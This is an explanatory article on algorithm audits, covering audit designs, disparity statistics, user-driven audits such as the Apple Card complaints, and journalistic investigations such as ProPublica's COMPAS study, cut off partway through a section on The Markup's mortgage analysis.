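# Algorithm audits: how reported harms become general tests

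## What is an algorithm audit?

An algorithm audit is a planned test of an automated system's behaviour against a stated question or standard. The system might rank search results, choose which part of a photograph to display, or screen job applicants. Researchers, journalists and companies run these audits, often from outside and without seeing the code. The method and its name come from earlier work by social scientists, who developed audits to detect racial discrimination by landlords and employers.

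Many audits begin with somebody's complaint. "This system wronged me" may well be true, but it is a claim about one decision, which could have many explanations. To test it, an auditor has to restate it as a claim about a pattern, such as "this system does X to group Y at rate Z". *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), an early overview of the method, illustrates the difference with YouTube. In 2012 some uploaders put pictures of their own cleavage on videos and labelled those videos as responses to popular topical clips, so that the site would recommend them next. A viewer who gets one such recommendation learns almost nothing about the recommender. If most people who watch political videos get them, the site has a problem, but finding that out takes many observations and some statistics. One person can sometimes discover a crude rule by trial and error, but many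 systems tailor their output to each user, so one person's results are weak evidence of what everyone else gets.

Either claim can also be true without the other. A system may reject an applicant unfairly even if it passes every group at the same rate, and it may judge an applicant correctly even if its pass rates are very unequal.

### From housing testers to résumés

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces audit studies to activism in the 1940s and 1950s, when US civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination in their own communities. The law did not yet protect civil rights, so the groups had to rely on persuasion, and some took their findings back to the organisations they had studied. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored much larger studies in which "testers", matched on everything relevant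 except race, looked for homes. The results showed widespread discrimination against Black tenants and buyers and influenced federal policy.

No two human testers match completely, and testers know what the study is about. One employment study, for example, opened its training with an introduction to employment discrimination. Testers are also expensive, so a study can afford only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can determine the result. A correspondence study avoids these problems by sending matched applications that differ in one trait, such as the name, and comparing the responses.

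The classic example is the experiment in Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 paper, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They took names from Massachusetts birth certificates that were far more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested and dropped names that people didn't associate with the intended race. Over 2001 and 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They sent four résumés in response to most advertisements, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose which résumé in each pair carried an African-American-sounding name.

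Résumés with white-sounding names drew a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American-sounding names. The names were assigned at random, so they must have caused the gap. Better credentials did not close it. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American-sounding names.

The experiment measured callbacks, not job offers. It used distinctive names as an imperfect stand-in for race, and it covered only jobs advertised in newspapers, though many people find work through friends. Vecchione and Barocas's paper calls this a "thin slice" of the hiring process. It cites a review of over 100 hiring audits, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 found substantial further discrimination after the callback. Later correspondence studies have been far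 larger, but most of them also stop at the callback.

### Five designs

The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no single landlord mattered much. An algorithm audit usually targets one company's system. Sandvig and colleagues point out that Google's share of the search market reached 98% in some countries, so it would make little sense to treat an audit of Google as a sample of "search engines". They liken the work to investigative reporting and expect companies to resist it. Their paper sets out five audit designs, which differ mainly in where the evidence comes from.

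In a code audit, the researcher obtains the program and reads it. This suits questions about explicit rules. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, used to list the airline's own flights first even when rivals' flights were shorter and cheaper. In 1984 a US regulator ordered the operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria and weights to anyone who asked. Disparities today tend to arise from many variables acting on particular data, so an auditor is unlikely to find a line of code that rejects applicants by race, and reading the code without the data will not reveal the disparities. Code can also be hard to interpret. Expert programmers publicly disagreed about what the published part of Reddit's ranking code did. Publishing all of a platform's code would also help spammers.

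A survey of users (the paper's term is "noninvasive user audit") relies on what people report seeing, or on searches and results that they agree to share. This captures real use but makes causes hard to establish. Because users aren't assigned to conditions at random, poorer users who get worse results may also have typed different queries. People may also misremember what they saw, though software that records the pages they visit can fix that. The sample also has to include enough of the affected group, and people are reluctant to share anything about their health or money.

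In a scraping audit, a script sends the system many queries and stores the results. A reporter at *The Atlantic* used this method to count 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix. Scraping can capture nearly all of a system's public output, but it can't show what a personalised system serves to different people, because the script doesn't behave like any of them. The lack of random assignment also makes it hard to establish cause. Scraping was legally risky too. One of the paper's four authors had been advised that it was almost certainly illegal under US anti-hacking law as it stood in 2014.

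Sock puppets are fake accounts run by software, and they are the audit design closest to the correspondence study. The researcher creates accounts that differ in one trait and compares what they receive, which gives good evidence that the trait caused any difference. The trait can be one that real people would hesitate to disclose, such as HIV status. The design shows how the system responds to a signal, but not how often real users send it. Enough fake accounts might also change the behaviour under study, and in 2014 nobody knew how many that would take.

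The crowdsourced audit replaces the software with paid people or volunteers, who do set tasks and submit the results. Sandvig and colleagues thought it the most promising of the five, since websites forbid bots but not people, and a crowd can run enough tests for statistical analysis. It costs more than a script, and I think it can isolate causes only as far as the set tasks control the conditions.

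An informal precedent for algorithm audits was BiddingForTravel, a website where customers of the travel company Priceline shared their bids for hotel rooms and the outcomes. By comparing these, they came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false, which no customer could have worked out from a single booking.

### Who runs the audit

The auditor's relation to the system's maker matters as much as the audit's design. In an external audit, outsiders work without the maker's help. They usually have only black-box access, so they can submit inputs and see outputs but can't see the code, model or data. They choose their own question and publish what they find. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of systems already in public use. Of these audits, 21 dealt mainly with discrimination and 29 with distortion, such as a search engine that favours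 certain news outlets.

In an internal audit, a company's own staff test its system. They can inspect everything and fix a fault before release, but the company decides what they test and whether to share the results. In a cooperative audit, outsiders test the system with access that the company grants. Sandvig and colleagues anticipated this arrangement when they suggested that a company with nothing to hide might consent to a sock puppet audit to win trust. The access is valuable, but it gives the company a chance to influence the audit's question, so readers should check who chose it.

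### Six parts of a testable claim

An auditable property is a claim about a system, stated precisely enough to test. It has six parts. The résumé experiment had all six, though it tested employers rather than software.

| Part | What it settles | In the résumé experiment |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which product, version and settings | Employers advertising office, sales and customer-service jobs in two Sunday newspapers |
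| Inputs | What the auditor submits or collects | 4,870 invented résumés |
| Groups | Whom the auditor compares, and by what marker | White-sounding and African-American-sounding names |
| Measure | Which outcome the auditor counts | A callback or e-mail offering an interview |
| Threshold | How large a difference matters | A gap too large to put down to chance |
| Unit of analysis | The level at which the auditor counts | One résumé, and separately one advertisement |

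Disputes about audits are often about one of these parts. The American Civil Liberties Union once ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. As Vecchione and colleagues recount, Amazon objected that the test had used a confidence setting of 80% instead of the 99% it recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default. The two sides had different systems in mind, and the ACLU's seems more useful to test if police departments leave the default alone. The date of an audit matters for the same reason. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, stress that the content algorithms select is constantly changing, so a result applies to the version that the auditor tested.

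The unit of analysis is easier to overlook. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. When the same data are counted by advertisement, about 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly because 83% called nobody back. Another 8.4% favoured the white-sounding names and 3.5% favoured the African-American-sounding ones. Both counts are correct, so naming the unit in advance prevents an auditor from picking the more convenient one afterwards.

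### Measuring a disparity

The simplest measure for a hiring tool is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, from the US government's 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. Other measures compare error rates, and they can conflict with the impact ratio.

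Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group pass a screening test, and 45 of 100 in another. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.45, so the impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which is below the threshold.

A gap like that could still be luck. The two-sample z-test measures how surprising it would be if both groups really had the same chance of passing:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined, which is 105 of 200, or 0.525. The denominator is about 0.071, the typical size of a chance difference between two groups this large. The observed difference is 0.15, so z is about 2.1. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

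It is worth having both the ratio and the z-test, because the ratio measures how large a gap is and the z-test measures whether it could easily be chance. If 12 of 20 applicants pass in one group and 9 of 20 in the other, the ratio is still 0.75, but z drops to about 0.95 and the gap could easily be noise. With 10,000 applicants in each group and pass rates of 60% and 57%, z rises above 4, but the ratio is 0.95, so the gap is small. Adverse impact usually means a difference that is both large enough to matter in practice and statistically significant. The résumé experiment meets both conditions, with a ratio of 0.67 and a z of about 4.1. But the ratio depends heavily on which outcome is compared. The shares of résumés that got no callback were 90.35% and 93.55%, which gives a ratio of 0.97 and makes the same gap look harmless.

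The z-test also assumes that each result is independent of the others, which is doubtful when one employer judges four of the résumés. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this, and the gap they found stayed significant.

So the screening test in the example shows a disparity worth investigating, but its cause is unclear from the numbers alone. The test may penalise something irrelevant to the job, or the two groups of applicants may differ in experience, perhaps because of where the employer advertised. An auditor could distinguish between these explanations by submitting matched applications, as in a correspondence study.

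A disparity found in an audit does not by itself prove that anyone broke the law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US statute on job discrimination, a claim based on unequal outcomes goes through three steps. The claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

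The legal status of the four-fifths rule is now uncertain. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion issued in June, concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and push employers to take race into account. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face such claims. But the federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, also planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026. An auditor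 can still use 0.8 as a threshold, but should be ready to justify it without relying on the guidelines.

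## How do users discover harms that experts missed?

The team behind one image-captioning system spent many months finding and reducing its gender and racial biases. After release, users complained about faults the team had never looked for, such as captions that called mosques and synagogues "churches". Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) cite this case in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* to explain why professional audits miss harms. Auditors test for the harms they have thought of, and they may not share users' backgrounds. Some faults also appear only when people use a system in ways its makers didn't foresee.

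Users run into such faults without looking for them. When they then investigate one, usually together, they are carrying out a user-driven audit, which Shen and colleagues call "everyday algorithm auditing". In several of the paper's 15 cases, the user who first noticed the problem was a researcher who came across it in private life. One was a professor who googled her own name and saw an advertisement linking it to an arrest record.

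### From a surprise to a remedy

Most of these audits start by accident, when somebody sees an output that looks wrong and tells other people. Together they propose explanations and test them, and if they attract enough attention, they press the company for a change. Many audits stop before that point, but the best-known one, in which Twitter users tested whether the site's automatic image cropping favoured white faces, went through every stage. Two cases from review sites better show what users can and can't establish.

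From about 2011, small business owners noticed good reviews vanishing from their Yelp pages after they turned down a sales call about advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's forum and suspected that the company was punishing them. Other users thought Yelp's filter was hiding reviews from accounts that looked fake, for instance because they had no profile picture and few friends. Owners studied which reviews had survived, and reviewers visited businesses and posted new reviews to see whether they would show up. But an owner who refused to advertise and then lost reviews couldn't see how many owners had refused and lost nothing, or had paid and lost reviews anyway. Nearly 700 lawsuits accumulated and none succeeded, which Shen and colleagues attribute to a lack of scientific evidence.

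Some Booking.com guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every item found that the site turned this into a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could check this by entering different marks. The site had no forum, so guests put their warnings in their hotel reviews. A researcher who had also found the problem by chance later confirmed it in a formal audit. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1 and let guests choose the overall score themselves.

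The attention a complaint receives is a poor guide to whether it is true. The business owners on Yelp got much more publicity than the Booking.com guests, even though the guests were right and the owners never proved their claim. Shen and colleagues suggest that the owners got more because they had livelihoods at stake and a place to talk.

A company's fix may also not last. Google announced in 2020 that it had stopped its translation service from assigning stereotyped pronouns to professions, but in 2021 users found the same problem in other languages. Some users try to counter the harm themselves instead of waiting for the company. On TikTok, people who believed the recommendation algorithm was suppressing videos by LGBTQ+ users and people of colour commented on those videos to boost them.

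### Where people look

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) watched 23 people search for harmful algorithmic behaviour. In interviews of about an hour, participants thought aloud while using Google Images. They first ran searches that the researchers expected to return biased results, such as for a librarian, a thug or a wedding, and then tried their own ideas. Over the next 14 days they kept a diary of problems with any system, and 22 of them filed 160 reports. Finally, in four workshops, groups of three to five each picked a report and tried to turn it into something a person in charge could act on.

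People's own exposure to bias strongly influenced what they searched for and what they noticed. Seventeen of the 23 participants drew on such experience, and 11 referred to their own identity. A participant who described herself as plus-size noticed how few body types appeared under "group of people". Another, who studied computer science, expected a search for computer scientists to return mostly men. One searched for maids because of the film *The Help*. One expert would be unlikely to think of all these searches, which is a good reason to have many different people look. However, a group will tend to overlook harms that none of its members has encountered. The researchers recruited for diversity, but nobody who volunteered described themselves as very conservative.

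Participants often disagreed about what they saw. In the results for "beautiful woman", one thought that every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Only 77 of the 160 diary reports described something that was both harmful and caused by an algorithm. However, the researchers had encouraged people to send in cases they were unsure about and paid them $5 for each of the first six.

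Ten participants said it was hard to know whether a bias existed. In one workshop, participants discussed a report that YouTube kept recommending game-design videos aimed at men. They said they would need to know the user's age, gender and search history, and whether the user had personalised advertising switched on. They had worked out for themselves that the report lacked the inputs and groups that an auditable property has to specify.

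### How participants divide the work

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, analysed 17,984 tweets from four cases. Two were the Twitter cropping complaints and the Apple Card, a credit card that users called sexist. The third was ImageNet Roulette, an art project that labelled people's photographs, often offensively, to expose biases in a widely used collection of training images. The fourth was Portrait AI, which redrew photographs as 18th-century European paintings, and users noticed that it made people of colour look white. The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand into five roles, then trained a classifier that was 88% accurate to sort the rest.

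| Role of the tweet | Apple Card | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Twitter cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesising: proposes a cause or a test | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Evidence collection: shares a result or a personal experience | 3.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 9.7% |
| Amplification: passes on news or brings people in | 85.1% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 4.7% |
| Contextualisation: relates the case to wider issues | 10.6% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 8.1% |
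| Escalation: reacts with emotion | 0.3% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 69.2% |

In every case, the median participant posted one tweet, and no more than 14% of participants tweeted twice. Participants shared plenty of evidence when a test required only a photograph, although many Portrait AI users were just showing off their portraits. People can't repeatedly apply for a credit card under different names, so the Apple Card tweets contained little evidence, most of it testimony.

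Li and colleagues conclude that amplification and escalation seem especially important for getting a response from companies and governments. That is plausible, but they chose four prominent cases, so they can't show how many equally publicized complaints got no response. Amplification also adds no evidence beyond the original report, however many people share it.

### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Goldman Sachs decided who got a card and on what terms. On 7 November, David Heinemeier Hansson, a well-known programmer, tweeted that the card was a "sexist program". His credit limit was 20 times his wife's. Wieczner and Morris (2019) reported in *Fortune* that hers was $57.24. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses legally share most of the property they acquire.

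His wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, wrote in her own statement, *About the Apple Card* (2019), that she had a higher credit score than her husband, a longer US credit history, no debts and no late payments. When she asked for a reason, staff told her, "It's just the algorithm." By then Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had replied to David Hansson's tweets that he too had received far better terms than his own wife. Within days of the complaints, the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

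Goldman Sachs replied that it did not collect or consider applicants' gender. But a lender can disadvantage women without knowing applicants' gender, by relying on something that differs between the sexes. US law often looks for disparate impact, which RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) explains means comparing outcomes regardless of intent. Linda Lacewell, the head of New York's financial regulator, opened an investigation. She said the state's ban on discrimination covered algorithms like any other method of judging credit, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Apple gets in trouble over the ‘sexism’ of its new Apple Card* (2019).

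The regulator published its findings 16 months later, in the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Investigators had read several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants and found no policy of judging women by a different standard. The Department's statisticians then took the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints, and ran a regression. In simplified form, a regression for this purpose fits an equation such as

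outcome = a + b × (credit characteristics) + c × (1 if the applicant is a woman, 0 if not)

The number c is the difference between women and men that remains after the equation accounts for factors such as income, debt and payment history. If c is close to zero, similar applicants got similar terms regardless of sex. The Department concluded that they did, and found no unlawful discrimination, either intentional or through disparate impact.

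The Department also asked the bank to explain its decision on everyone who had complained to the regulator, and the bank could do so in every case. Spouses who shared their finances typically had different credit scores and histories. For example, only one spouse might be named on the mortgage, or one might have several credit cards and the other just one. Many complainants wrongly believed that sharing finances entitled them to equal terms. The card also allowed no additional users on an account, so each spouse had to apply alone.

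Many of the problems customers complained about were real. Jamie Hansson's limit was far lower than her husband's, and nobody would tell her why. The Department criticised the bank for its customer service and lack of transparency. Federal law required lenders to explain a refusal but not a low limit. Customers also had to wait six months to appeal, a rule the bank dropped after the outcry. But the investigation did not support the general claim that the card discriminated against women, as the law defines discrimination.

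That form is narrower than the question many people had in mind. If wives are less often named on mortgages, they will tend to have thinner credit histories and lower limits, and a regression that controls for credit history will treat this gap as explained. The Department noted that lawful credit data can carry past discrimination forward. It did not publish the raw gap between women and men, the variables in its regression, the size of c, or the reasons for Jamie Hansson's limit, which is hard to reconcile with the credit record she described. It also did not explain how it identified applicants' sex when the bank said it had not collected that information.

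Liz O'Sullivan objected in TechCrunch that the Department's method fell far short of what modern algorithm auditors expect. Li and colleagues quote her as having "no doubt" that the algorithm discriminated, though she conceded that researchers lacked the data and models needed to validate this. The Department's analysis is much better evidence than the tweets on whether women got worse terms than men with similar credit. There are no public figures on whether women got lower limits overall. Even so, a year after the Department's report, DeVos and colleagues listed the case as one of users "uncovering gender bias".

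### What one person cannot see

Some harms are visible in a single output. When Google Photos labelled a man's Black friends as "gorillas", one case was enough to show a problem, because that should never happen. Shen and colleagues call finding such harms instance-based auditing. In comparison-based auditing, the harm is a difference between groups, so a user has to collect many results to show it exists.

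In hiring, users can rarely make that comparison, because a rejected applicant sees only their own result. Take the screening test from the previous section, which passed 60 of 100 people in one group and 45 of 100 in another. At the first group's pass rate, 40 people in the second group would have failed instead of 55. None of the 55 can tell whether they are among the 15 who would have passed at that rate. They usually can't resubmit the application under a different name to find out, and they may not know that software was involved.

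The Hanssons could at least compare two results, because they were married. But collecting such pairs from social media doesn't produce a rate. Suppose 20,000 couples apply for a card, and in 2% of them, for reasons unconnected with sex, one spouse's limit is ten times the other's. The wife will have the lower limit in about 200 of those 400 couples. If those 200 post about it after reading a story like the Hanssons', and the other 200 think nothing of it, the public will see 200 true accounts of wives with lower limits and none of husbands with lower limits, even though the system has no bias against women.

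People also complain only when a result surprises them. Almost everyone who complained to the New York State Department of Financial Services did so because earlier applications had led them to expect better, and most had good access to credit elsewhere. Someone used to being turned down has less reason to suspect the algorithm, so the people a biased system hurts most may complain least. Jamie Hansson said in her statement that her credit limit didn't matter for her livelihood, but that it would for a woman trying to leave an abusive relationship.

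### Users auditing generative AI

Generative AI removes part of this problem, since anyone can change a word in a prompt and compare the results. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 45 students test Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with a tool that displays the results of two prompts side by side. The students filed 164 reports, 74% of which relied on comparing prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

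The students still focused mostly on race and gender, which accounted for 37% and 32% of the 205 labels they used for affected groups. Those who read more of the tool's worked examples found more problems per prompt, but they often submitted close variations on the examples. Ten industry practitioners who reviewed the work liked the students' explanations of why an output was harmful and to whom, which ordinary preference ratings don't provide. A pair of prompts can suggest a disparity, but measuring it takes many more images.

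Other researchers are trying to widen the comparison. In a trial with five people, Maldaner, Deng and colleagues (*MIRAGE*, 2025) found that participants noticed new details when they could see several image generators' output together. *Vipera* (2025) describes a tool that suggests further criteria to check, so an auditor can move from a first impression to a systematic test. *MonitrLLM* (2026) pools real conversations with language models that community members donate, along with what they wanted and how well they thought each conversation went. These records could supply some of the ordinary cases that nobody posts about.

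However, seeing the comparison may not be enough. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model play characters of different races, genders and political views and choose between two actions in everyday situations. They searched for situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly and kept 506. Then 500 US adults saw pairs drawn from 306 of these and chose the case in each pair that more urgently needed a review for bias. The study shows how people judge disparities that someone else has already found, but it can't show how common such bias is in real products, because the researchers searched for differences and used invented characters.

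Participants agreed with one another barely more often than chance, 52.9% of the time. They gave cases with larger gaps between groups higher priority only when the groups were political. In their written explanations, they often asked whether the difference seemed realistic and tended to dismiss it if it did. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, and another thought it "definitely fits". User-driven audits begin when somebody is surprised, so a stereotype that most users find believable may never start one.

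## How do journalists turn a suspicion into a measurement?

The couples who complained about the Apple Card could compare their own two credit limits, but only the bank had everyone else's. Reporters who investigate an algorithm spend much of their time trying to get records covering many people, so they can count how often a harm occurs and whom it affects.

### The reporter's method

An investigation usually starts from a tip, a complaint or a question officials have not answered. The reporter then looks for data, and the choice of method depends heavily on what they find. *How Journalists Can Systematically Critique Algorithms* (Trielli and Diakopoulos, 2020) describes the options at each level of access.

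A system's source code is the hardest thing for a reporter to get. The newsroom ProPublica had to go to federal court for the code of a program that New York used to analyse DNA from crime scenes. A reporter who has the system's inputs and outputs can use a regression to estimate how the inputs determine the outputs. Chicago, for example, published the risk scores of 399,000 people whom an algorithm had rated on their chance of being involved in a shooting, along with details such as age and arrests. The *New York Times* found that gang membership had little effect on the score, contrary to what the police had said. A reporter who has only the outputs needs a second set of records to compare them with. Some reporters create their own data by scraping a website or submitting test inputs. When none of this is possible, they can still interview the people affected and read the manuals.

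The next step is to choose a comparison group. If a lender refuses 20% of its Black applicants, a reader needs to know what percentage of white applicants it refuses. The lender will probably say that the two groups had different finances. A statistical model, such as the regression used on the Apple Card data, is meant to account for such differences.

The reporter then asks the company for a reply and publishes the findings, in the best cases with the data and code. In the two American investigations below, these last two steps changed how the numbers could be interpreted.

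### ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool, made by a company then called Northpointe, that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Judges use the scores to help decide, for example, whether to release someone before trial. Eric Holder, as US attorney general, had warned that risk scores might worsen disparities in the justice system and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them, but the commission was not doing so. A 2013 review of 19 such tools had found that usually only one or two US studies had checked a tool's validity, and that the tool's own developers had often conducted them.

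So ProPublica did its own study, described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). The reporters picked Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. They requested records and got the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, then used names and dates of birth to find each person's later criminal record. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of these matches were wrong.

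They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them within two years for a new crime, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. This followed Northpointe's own guide, which described the score as a prediction of a new offence within two years. They treated scores of 5 and above, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as "higher risk". The comparison of errors covered 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

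| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

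Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk rating.

ProPublica also ran a regression to compare defendants of the same age and sex, with similar criminal records and the same later behaviour. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score. But the COMPAS survey has more than 130 questions and the regression used only a few facts about each person, so the remaining gap may come from answers the reporters didn't have.

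### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe responded with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that the scores meant the same risk for both groups. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of those who were Black and 59% of those who were white reoffended, so a judge could read the rating the same way for either group. The company called the difference in errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently.

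ProPublica answered that this was a judge's perspective. A defendant who won't reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of being rated higher-risk anyway, which was 45% for Black defendants who didn't reoffend and 23% for white defendants who didn't. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still biased from the defendant's.

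The company also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* points out that the company's user guide treats both as a reason for closer supervision. Counting only the high scores increased the disparity. Black defendants who didn't reoffend were then three times as likely as white defendants who didn't reoffend to be in the high-risk group.

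Much of the argument depends on which people go in the denominator. The 45% is a share of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, and the 63% is a share of those rated higher risk. These are easy to mix up, and ProPublica did so in its reply, where it described the 45% and 23% as the shares of higher-risk defendants the tool had misclassified. Those shares were 37% and 41%. In its technical response, ProPublica also said that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, which contradicts its own table.

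### Why both could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' numbers are tied together by a formula:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated higher risk who do reoffend. This was Northpointe's measure.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk.
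- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool rated higher risk. This was ProPublica's main measure.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,200 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 600 people reoffend. The tool flags 65% of them, or 390. With a PPV of 0.6, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones, so the tool also flags 260 of the 600 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of about 43%.

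In the second group the base rate is 0.4, so 480 people reoffend and the tool catches 312. With the same ratio of wrong to correct warnings, it also flags 208 people who don't reoffend. But 720 people in this group don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is only about 29%. Northpointe's measure, the share of warnings that are correct, is therefore the same for both groups, while the false positive rate, which ProPublica used, is very different.

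Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 29% without changing the PPV would mean missing about 57% of its reoffenders instead of 35%. The inequality would then be in false negatives instead of false positives. The gap in Broward County was even wider than in this example because both error rates differed.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. (Mullainathan had also co-written the résumé experiment.) They considered three conditions:

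- Among people given a 30% risk, 30% should reoffend in each group, and likewise for every other score.
- People who reoffend should have the same average score in each group.
- People who don't reoffend should have the same average score in each group.

A method, whether an algorithm or a human judge, can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

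Risk scores can be wrong equally often about Black and white defendants if the same rating is allowed to mean a different likelihood of reoffending for each group. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* (2016) reports that Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores to equalize their error rates. Under this interpretation, 69% of Black defendants rated higher risk reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants. A judge would have to read the rating differently depending on the defendant's race to use it accurately. Broward County kept using the scores as before.

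Mathematics alone can't determine which measure should count. But a gap in false positive rates is weak evidence that something is wrong with the tool, because any imperfect tool whose ratings are equally reliable for both groups will have unequal error rates if the groups' base rates differ. The gap is much better evidence of who is harmed by the tool's mistakes. That seems a good reason to report it if a higher-risk rating can keep someone in jail, but the claim "COMPAS is biased" is too vague to test until someone specifies the measure.

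### Arrests and missing cases

Both sides also treated a new arrest as a new crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, object that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. If police are more likely to catch a Black offender than a white one, then some of the white defendants in the "did not reoffend" row did reoffend, and the true PPV for white defendants is higher than 59%. Scores that predict arrest equally well for both groups could therefore exaggerate the risk of crime for Black defendants. Policing might also explain part of the difference in base rates, but the Broward records can't show how much.

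ProPublica published its data and code, and three years later an outsider found a mistake in them. The reporters had meant to include only people they could follow for two years, but Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that they had applied this rule only to people who didn't reoffend. As a result, the data included 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded. Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

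The false positive rates stayed the same because they count only people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's best-known finding survived. PPV, Northpointe's preferred measure, fell from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. Nobody could have found the problem from the article alone. Northpointe and many of the academics who made this one of the most widely used datasets in fairness research had analysed the same files without spotting it.

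### The Markup's mortgage study

In 2018 the reporter Emmanuel Martinez found that Black applicants in Philadelphia were almost three times as likely as white ones to be refused a mortgage, even when their finances were similar. The lending industry replied that the public data lacked three things that lenders look at: the applicant's debt payments as a share of income, the loan's size relative to the home's value, and the applicant's credit score. The US government then began to publish the first two. In *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (2021), a study for the technology newsroom The Markup, Martinez tested whether those two factors explained the gap.

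The data came from mortgage application records that a 1975 law requires lenders to report. Of more than 17 million records for 2019, Martinez kept about 2.4 million. These were applications for conventional mortgages, which have no government backing, on homes the buyers planned to live in, and each had ended in a loan or a refusal. The regression had 17 variables, including race, income, the two newly published ratios and the white share of the neighbourhood's population.

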